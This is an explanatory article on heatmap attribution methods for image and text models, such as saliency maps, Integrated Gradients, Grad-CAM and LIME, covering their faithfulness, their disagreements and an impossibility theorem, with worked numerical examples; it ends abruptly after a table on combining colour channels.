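# Heatmap explanations of image and text models: saliency maps, SmoothGrad, token highlighting and attention views

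## What a heatmap explanation is

A heatmap explanation is a picture of one input to a machine-learning model, coloured to show how much each part of the input mattered to one of the model's outputs. In an image the parts are pixels or regions, and in a text they are words or fragments of words. Underneath the colours lies a list of numbers, the attribution scores, with one number per part. A method computes these scores from the model, and a plotting program turns them into colours. Researchers use the names saliency map, sensitivity map and attribution map for such pictures, often interchangeably. (Computer vision also has another use of "saliency map", for a map of where human eyes go first in a picture. That is a different subject.)

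*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a gazelle beside a heatmap for the class "gazelle", one of a thousand classes into which a neural network sorts photographs. A pixel in the heatmap is light if a tiny change to that pixel in the photograph would change the network's gazelle score a lot, and dark otherwise. The light pixels have some connection with the animal, but many are scattered seemingly at random, and their match with the regions a person would pick out is, in the paper's words, "rough at best".

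For text, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained three networks to judge the sentiment of sentences and drew a heatmap for each using the sentence "I hate the movie". The word "hate" stands out in all three maps. The other words have scores of almost zero in the map for the network that processes the sentence in both directions.

Both pictures are meant to show which parts of this input mattered to this output of this model. A map for "gazelle" need not resemble a map for "grass" made from the same photograph, and neither describes how the network treats gazelles in general. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. It rejects one specimen as *versicolor* because the petals are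 too small and another because they are too large. Averaging over all the flowers could cancel out these two reasons, whereas explaining each decision separately preserves them.

### Features, scores and gradients

A *feature* is any part of the input that receives its own score. In a colour image, the smallest possible feature is a *pixel channel*, which is one of the three numbers that give a pixel's red, green and blue values. In the common 8-bit format, each number ranges from 0 to 255. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these input values. A method that scores them all produces three scores per pixel, which have to be combined into one before the heatmap is drawn.

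A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or word pieces. Since a network cannot do arithmetic on a word, it replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned during training. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, used lists of ten numbers for film reviews, and Li and colleagues used sixty, so the merging problem is larger than with pixels. Li and colleagues avoided it by drawing a separate cell for each number in each word's embedding. The usual practice now is token highlighting, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with one importance score for each of the $n$ tokens.

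A classifier computes one number per class, the *class score* or logit, and then converts all the scores together into probabilities. Heatmap methods usually explain the score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the score for generating images typical of a class, because the probability of "gazelle" also rises when the scores of all the other classes fall, so it can change for reasons unrelated to gazelles.

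The *input gradient* lists, for each input value, the rate at which the class score changes as that value changes slightly. If raising one pixel channel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, that channel's entry is 2. In symbols, the entry for input $x_i$ and class $c$ is $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes every entry in one backward pass, so gradient maps take very little compute.

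Many methods also need a *baseline*, an input that stands for "nothing there". They divide up the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data, or an input made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of the image. The model does not determine which baseline is right.

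### Importance in a model with three inputs

It would be natural to suppose that "importance" becomes ambiguous only in large networks. But it is already ambiguous in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Let the score be

$$S = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0x_3,$$

and let the inputs be 1, 3 and 5. The score is then 2 − 3 + 0 = −1.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0 |
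| Weight × value | 2 | −3 | 0 |

Input 1 is the most important by weight, because a small change to it moves the score twice as far as the same change to input 2. Input 2 is the most important by product, because it lowered the score by 3, while input 1 raised it by only 2. Input 3 has the largest value but doesn't matter by either measure.

Both rows are correct, and both definitions appear in the literature. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model like this one and measure a pixel's importance by the size of its weight. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the product makes sense if importance means an input's contribution to the total. But they also note that if black has the value 0, a map of products can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

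The problem with the black ball comes from the baseline. Weight times value measures each input's contribution relative to a baseline of all zeros. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1), the contributions become (0, −2, 0), so input 1, which ranked first by weight, contributes nothing. More generally, Sarpong and Commey write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

Real networks also use the *ReLU*, the function $\max(x, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs behaves exactly like a linear model close enough to almost any input, and the input gradient is the list of that local model's weights. The gradient therefore seems a natural measure, but the local model can be uninformative. With a ReLU after the three-input example, the output is $\max(-1, 0) = 0$. Small changes to the inputs leave it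 at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0) and the heatmap is blank, even though raising input 1 from 1 to 2 would lift the output to 1. Baehrens and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that the gradient gives no meaningful explanation where the model's output is flat.

### From digits to words to attention

That paper, published in a journal in 2010, developed the use of gradients to explain single decisions. One of its experiments produced pictures much like modern heatmaps. The researchers trained a classifier to tell handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes but does not compute probabilities, so they fitted a second, smoother classifier to approximate it and took the gradient of that one. The two classifiers gave different labels to only 2% of the test digits. For a "two", the picture marked the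 missing strokes that would have turned it into an "eight".

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks for photographs. They computed the gradient of the class score, took its absolute value, and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. They then used the maps to locate objects in a public competition, although their network had learned only from labels for whole images. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. The competition tested whether the maps found the object, but a network may base its answer on something else in the picture.

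Denil and colleagues applied the technique to text in 2014, scoring the words and sentences of film reviews and using the highest-scoring sentences as automatic summaries. The maps of "I hate the movie" came a year later. In the same period, Bahdanau and colleagues published a different kind of picture, which the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) reproduces. It is a grid with the words of an English sentence along one side and those of its French translation along the other. The grey value of each cell shows an attention weight, the share of attention that the translation network gave to one English word while producing one French word. These weights are part of the network's calculation, but researchers came to dispute whether they also explain its output. For images, Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017 to reduce the graininess of gradient maps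 by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.

In 2026 heatmaps are routine in some fields. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies of software that analyses digitised tissue slides. Familiar methods in this field include attention maps and Grad-CAM, a coarser relative of the gradient map that works on regions instead of pixels. The field has not agreed that it needs these methods, and a panel of 37 experts convened by the oncology society ESMO rated explainability as recommended but not essential for AI-based biomarkers. Innani and colleagues hold that an explanation is not always required but helps to build trust. For language models, Sun studies highlighted words in fact-checking, where a person must decide whether to believe a model's verdict on a claim. Methods of this kind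 now extend to models that generate long answers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the *faithfulness* of an explanation, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and its *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people. A heatmap can have either without the other. A pathologist or fact-checker will first notice whether a heatmap makes sense, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this is the wrong way to judge whether it is faithful.

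A heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong about why a network gave its answer. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), Yang and Kim pasted objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, so that every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. They then trained a network to name the scene. It was right 94.0% of the time with the objects present and 95.5% of the time with them removed, so the objects didn't help it. A heatmap for "bamboo forest" that neatly outlined the dog would therefore be wrong, but it would look convincing because the dog is the most striking thing in the picture. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) found errors of this type in tests where the experimenters knew which object the model relied on. Every method tested moved part of its score from that object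 to irrelevant ones when these were in view.

A heatmap can also look absurd but correctly show what the model relied on. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses well. For some horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained only a line of text naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the data set had such a tag. Cutting out the tag made the classifier's decision for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

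The cutting and pasting makes this case strong. The map alone only raised a suspicion, and a recent experiment suggests that it might have done so even if the model had not relied on the highlighted area. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with a watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The watermark helped to distinguish the classes only in the first condition. Yet all five methods, including the one behind the horse finding, highlighted the watermark in test pictures under every condition. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores for that area, while its usefulness as a clue to the class during training explained at most 3%.

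This is a problem for anyone who uses heatmaps to find out what a network has learned. It is a little less of a problem for faithfulness in the strict sense, because an unfamiliar watermark may well change a network's score even if the network never learned to exploit it, and a map that highlights the watermark would then be correct. Not every method behaves this way in every setting. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, reports a small test with a white square in the corner of the automobile pictures. The brightest point of the gradient map fell inside the square in 96% of marked test pictures for a network trained with the square, and in 0% for a network trained without it. The two experiments used different methods and measures (an average over the watermark in one, the single brightest point in the other), so their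 results do not directly contradict each other.

In one text example, Li and colleagues gave their simplest network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", and the map emphasised only the second half. But the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second half on its own as positive, so it must have relied on words that the map did not emphasise.

Sun adds *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, although the maps had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness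 because a person who could tell by looking whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map.

They do not expect any method to pass such tests perfectly. A heatmap reduces a long calculation to one number per pixel or word, so it loses information, and anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it misleads. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking where a method is faithful enough to be useful. For instance, a method might do well on the sentiment of film reviews and badly on question answering.

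## Three meanings of pixel importance: sensitivity, contribution and the effect of removal

Judging whether a heatmap is faithful to a model requires knowing what its numbers measure, and the common methods measure at least three different things. *Sensitivity* is the rate at which the class score changes when one input value changes slightly. *Contribution* is one input value's share of the difference between the class score for the whole input and the score for a baseline. The *removal effect* is the change in the class score after deleting an input value or replacing it with something neutral.

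In the linear model with three inputs, the output was most sensitive to the first input, which had the largest weight, but the second contributed most because its product of weight and value was largest. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains that the two measures have different uses. An investor needs the sensitivities to decide where to invest a spare dollar, and the contributions to see which investments produced most of their capital.

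Contribution and removal effect coincide in every linear model if the baseline is zero and "removed" means "set to zero". It takes a model with a bend in it to pull them apart, and two inputs are enough:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

The function's output is the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. The inputs could stand for the evidence for "dog" in two patches of a photograph, where either patch is enough on its own. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) builds this function from a single ReLU unit, $h = \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with output $1 - h$. The output is 1 for the real input, (1, 1), and 0 for the baseline, (0, 0).

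### Sensitivity: the raw gradient

Simonyan and colleagues justify the gradient map with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the network with a linear approximation close to the photograph $I_0$:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w \cdot (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The pixels with the largest entries in $w$ need the smallest change to move the score by a given amount. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, but that is a guess about how networks behave and doesn't follow from the definition.

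For the two-input function at (1, 1), the inputs sum to 2, and the output would not change unless that sum fell below 1. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and the heatmap is blank. At (0.3, 0.3), where there is much less evidence for "dog", the gradient is (1, 1).

The blank map correctly shows that small changes to the input would not change the output. Ancona and colleagues recommend sensitivity for questions about how to change an input to get a different output. One use is constructing adversarial images, photographs with tiny alterations that make a network give a wrong answer.

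### Contribution: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation

*Gradient times input* gives each input the score $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Researchers first proposed it to make maps sharper, but Ancona and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, which the method multiplies by. A better reason to multiply is that the product estimates how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between the input's current value and zero.

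In the two-input example it doesn't, because each score is 1 × 0 = 0 although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. The estimate can also be far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit whose output is $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 10.01$ the output is 0.01, but gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 10.01, offset by a score of −10 for the constant term. At $x = 9.99$ both scores are zero.

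*Integrated Gradients*, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaces the gradient at the input with an average of gradients. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages each input's gradient along the way. It then multiplies that average by the distance the input has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

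On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal $\alpha$ and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so its score is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

The two scores sum to 1, which is exactly the difference between the outputs. This is no accident. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

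$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores on the right. Researchers call this equality *completeness*. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a person read a score as a portion of the change in the output.

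The derivation requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line. Sundararajan and colleagues stated a weaker condition, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the result can fail under it. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were enough.

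"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" derives its method, integrated gradients, from axioms because a strange experimental result could be the fault of the altered test images, the model or the attribution method, with no way to tell which. One axiom is that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Raw gradients violate this whenever the output has gone flat, because the gradient is then zero. Another axiom requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their layers are arranged.

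Many methods satisfy both axioms, because neither axiom requires a straight path. Suppose the path first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then raises $x_2$. The output reaches its maximum while $x_1$ is rising, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The opposite order reverses the scores, and both results are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

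One can also average the results over every possible order, which gives *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory behind the popular SHAP methods. For the two-input example, the average is again 0.5 each. But for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

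*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each added to its activation. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), the guiding principle is conservation, which means that the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. A common variant adds a small number ε to the denominator, which prevents division by nearly zero and absorbs some of the relevance when the incoming contributions are weak or contradictory.

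In the two-input network at (1, 1), the hidden unit $h$ is 0 and the output is $1 - 0$. The constant term supplied all of the output, so it receives all of the relevance and the inputs receive none. Gradient times input also gave zero for both inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove that, when ε is small enough to neglect, the ε variant equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. With some other units, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, the two methods give different results, and in the experiments the relevance scores were concentrated on a few features.

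Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to avoid these zeros. It also works backwards through the layers, but it passes back each unit's difference from its value at the baseline. In the example, $h$ goes from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the real input, so there is a difference to share out, and each input gets 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is faster than Integrated Gradients and usually approximates it well, except in networks that multiply features together.

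### The effect of removal: occlusion and LIME

*Occlusion* is the most direct of all these methods. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and watched how the classifier's output changed. Moving a grey patch across the picture and recording the output at each position produces a heatmap. In the version that Ancona and colleagues study, the "patch" is a single input value set to zero:

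$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0).$$

In the two-input example, covering either input leaves the other at 1, so the output stays at 1 and both scores are 0. Covering both inputs lowers the output by 1.

The size of the patch therefore matters. In an illustration by Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrates on the main subject of the photograph only when the patches are large. Occlusion is also slow. Covering the pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph one at a time takes 50,176 runs of the network, while a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass.

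Ancona and colleagues rewrite occlusion to show how close it is to the gradient methods. An input's score equals its value times its average gradient as that input alone rises from zero and the others keep their real values. Gradient times input uses the gradient at a single point, Integrated Gradients averages it along the diagonal from the baseline, and occlusion averages it along one edge. At (1, 1), the output is flat along the whole of each edge but only half of the diagonal.

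*LIME* measures how the output changes when many input features are removed in different combinations. It runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the scores. For images, the features are usually *super-pixels*, connected regions of similar or related pixels.

In the two-input example, LIME can switch each input on or off, which gives four combinations. The output is 0 when both inputs are off and 1 otherwise. If all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting linear model has a constant of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each input. The weight for $x_1$ is the average of two removal effects, because removing $x_1$ changes nothing when $x_2$ is present but lowers the output by 1 when $x_2$ is absent.

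This result depends on which copies LIME makes. Bilodeau and colleagues define a version that adds small random amounts to the input values. If all the copies stay close to (1, 1), the output is always 1, and a linear model with a constant term fits the data with weights of zero. LIME can therefore measure something close to sensitivity or to contribution, depending on a setting that the heatmap doesn't show.

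### Saturation

The flat region in the example is a case of *saturation*. The inputs have pushed the output to a ceiling, where no small change to an input changes it. The table compares the scores with those for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where the output requires both inputs, not just one.

| Method | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
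| Relevance propagation (ε variant, ReLU network) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| LIME, inputs on or off, equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The output in both columns is 1, and at the baseline it is 0. In the first column, the occlusion scores sum to 0 because the output stays at 1 when either input is removed. In the second, they sum to 2 because removing either input reduces the output to 0.

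It is tempting to pick the row that looks most sensible and call the others mistakes. For the first function, most people would probably pick 0.5 and 0.5. But suppose a photographer wants to know whether retouching one patch of the picture will change the label. The correct answer is that it won't, and the gradient and occlusion both imply this. Someone who wants to know why this photograph scores higher than a blank one needs the contributions, and for them a pair of zeros would be misleading. The real mistake is to read a zero from one method as the answer to a question that belongs to another, for instance by concluding from a blank gradient map that the network made no use of the dog. (The exception is gradient times input. If someone uses it to estimate contributions, its zeros in the first column are a poor estimate.)

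Ancona and colleagues say that a method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every group of $n$ features, the group's scores sum to the change in output from removing the whole group. Scores that answered all the removal questions at once would have to satisfy this for every $n$. For the first function, removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone changes nothing, so each score must be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores must also sum to 1. No two numbers meet both conditions, because one number per feature cannot record how the features interact. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare, which include occlusion and Integrated Gradients, satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly.

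They also measured how far the methods fall short by removing random groups of features and correlating the resulting changes in output with the summed scores. Occlusion did best for very small groups, but its correlation fell as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many features. For one image of a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. Adding a single white pixel there hardly matters, but adding many would make the digit look less like a zero. When the researchers deleted pixels in order of their scores, following occlusion's ranking changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, following Integrated Gradients' ranking changed it more.

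All the methods gave the same results for a shallow network that classified film reviews. The network was nearly linear, so each word contributed to its output almost independently of the other words.

### Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation

Two very popular methods do not fit neatly under any of the three meanings.

*Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on an inner layer of a convolutional network. Such a layer consists of many *channels*, each of which is a small grid of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place in the picture. In the last convolutional layer of the networks they used, the grids measure 14 by 14. The method has four steps:

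1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in every channel, and average the gradients within each channel. The average, $\alpha_k$, is the weight of channel $k$.
2. Multiply each channel's grid $A^k$ by its weight and add the grids together, which gives $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$.
3. Apply a ReLU, so that negative values become zero.
4. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the photograph by smooth interpolation.

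Suppose there are two channels on a 2-by-2 grid. The first has the value 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere. Its gradients are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The second has the value 3 in the bottom right cell, zeros elsewhere, and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. The ReLU sets the −3 to zero and leaves the 2 unchanged.

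Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted to show only evidence for the class, and negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and were worse at locating objects. The maps are coarse, since each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, but they separate classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

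Of the three meanings, Grad-CAM comes closest to contribution. It multiplies activations by gradients averaged over each channel, so it resembles gradient times input computed at an inner layer, with a baseline of zero activation. The two match exactly in networks where each channel's average feeds directly into a weighted sum. There, apart from a constant factor, the map before the ReLU divides the class score among the places in the grid. In other networks, averaging the gradients makes the results differ. In the small example, gradient times activation for the top left cell would be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, whereas Grad-CAM gives 2. The ReLU then removes negative values, which count against the class. The scores also belong to cells of an inner layer, and each cell depends on a larger area of the photograph than the patch it covers in the enlarged map. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps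 look very similar to occlusion maps and take far less computation, but similarity in some pictures doesn't mean that Grad-CAM measures the effect of removal.

*Guided Backpropagation*, from *Striving for Simplicity* by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), changes the gradient. Ordinary backpropagation stops at any ReLU that was inactive when the network processed the image. Guided Backpropagation, as Shrikumar and colleagues describe it, also stops at any ReLU that receives a negative gradient from above. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel therefore stands out only if it is connected to the output by a path on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. This removes many pixels, and the survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the remaining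 picture as slightly sharper than a plain gradient map.

What the remaining numbers measure is hard to say, as the two-input function shows. In the network with the output $1 - h$, the gradient that reaches the hidden unit is −1. Guided Backpropagation discards it, so both inputs get 0, even at (0.3, 0.3), where the true gradient is (1, 1). But one can also build the function as

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

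which gives the same output for all inputs that are not negative. At (1, 1) the gradients through the two terms are +1 and −1 and should cancel. Guided Backpropagation keeps the first and drops the second, so both inputs now get 1. Two networks that behave identically on every picture thus produce opposite heatmaps. Whatever the scores describe, it is neither the sensitivity of the output nor an input's contribution to it, and no removal took place. (Researchers who later replaced trained weights with random ones found further grounds for doubt.) At most, the map shows where the network finds positive evidence for the patterns that its units detect.

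### How far the methods disagree

Methods that measure different things should give different results on real models, and these do. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six methods to the same predictions: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They used two tables, one of criminal defendants and one of loan applicants, along with news articles and photographs. They measured agreement mainly by the fraction of top-ranked features that two methods share and by the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

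On tabular data, the disagreement between methods matches the distinction between sensitivity and contribution. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each in the second. For the neural network trained on data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning features near the top of one method's list tended to be near the bottom of the other's.

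In most comparisons for the news classifier, fewer than 10% of the eleven highest-ranked words held the same position in both lists.

The ​strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on the photographs. The rank correlation was 0.898 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail is responsible, since the first pair ranked super-pixels and the second ranked individual pixels. That may be right, but LIME and KernelSHAP also both measure importance by switching regions on and off, whereas Integrated Gradients measures contribution and SmoothGrad measures a smoothed sensitivity. These different meanings of importance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly on pixels, including methods that agreed on the tables.

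Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. In a separate online study, the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

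*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is faithful. If the methods measure different things, we would expect them to differ on a model that uses its inputs in a complicated way.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a common kind of question, Integrated Gradients and SHAP do not deserve their reputation, based on axioms such as completeness, for being more reliable than raw gradients. The question is how the model's output would change if one feature of this input moved up or down by a moderate amount. A rejected loan applicant asks this when wondering whether a higher credit score would help, as does a radiologist who wonders whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

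The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline, which may be one input or a distribution of inputs. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP in its usual form, which fills in missing features without regard to the values of the others. The theorem doesn't cover the raw gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which don't have both properties.

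Now fix an input, one feature, a distance δ and two different ways in which the output might behave as the feature moves by up to δ in either direction. In one, for example, the output rises with the feature, and in the other it falls. A user looks at the scores and decides by any rule whatever, possibly with the help of a coin, which of the two behaviours the model has. Let the specificity be the probability that the user correctly recognises the first behaviour, and the true positive rate the probability of correctly recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model with that behaviour. Then

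$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{true positive rate}.$$

Tossing a fair coin instead of using the scores achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit, so using the scores is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must put some weight on values more than δ away. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that follow either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't.

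A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the feature be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. If two functions both equal 1 at the baseline and at the input, both get a score of 0, even if one is rising at the input and the other is falling. A function can also rise from 0 at the baseline to 2, then fall to 1 at the input. Its score is +1, although raising the feature slightly would lower the output. The general proof uses the same method. It keeps the model unchanged near the input and alters it farther away until the score takes any desired value.

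So a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem concerns what a person can infer from Integrated Gradients scores about changes near the input. Those scores are still shares of the difference from the baseline, and the method still satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the result when they summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

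The result also describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data might be better behaved than the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images. The image experiments varied single pixels, which is a harsh test for methods that people mostly use to find regions.

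Under the theorem, the gradient can still perfectly distinguish a feature with almost no local effect from one with a clear effect, provided that the change δ is small enough for the model in question. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes, because their scores still depend on the faraway baseline.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output is known never to change by more than the input does, and the aim is to detect whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can shift the output by 0.01. By their formula, five runs with random changes have at least a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the same test on ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs.

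## How scores are turned into colours

To draw a gradient map of a colour photograph, software has to reduce the three scores at each pixel to a single colour, and each step involves a choice that can change the picture. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a common method, taken from the SmoothGrad paper. The software converts every score to its absolute value, adds up the three values at each pixel, and lowers the largest sums to a cap. A plotting program then maps the remaining range to shades from black to white.

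### Combining the colour channels

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024), a study of explanations for networks that detect damaged barley grains, lists four ways to merge the scores $R_1, \dots, R_C$ of a pixel's $C$ channels: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value, and the norm $\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_i R_i^2}$. Suppose pixel P has gradients of 3, −2 and −1 for red, green and blue, and pixel Q has a gradient of 1 for each.

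| | P (3, −2, −1) | Q (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 3 | 1 |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 |
| Norm | 2.16 | 1 |
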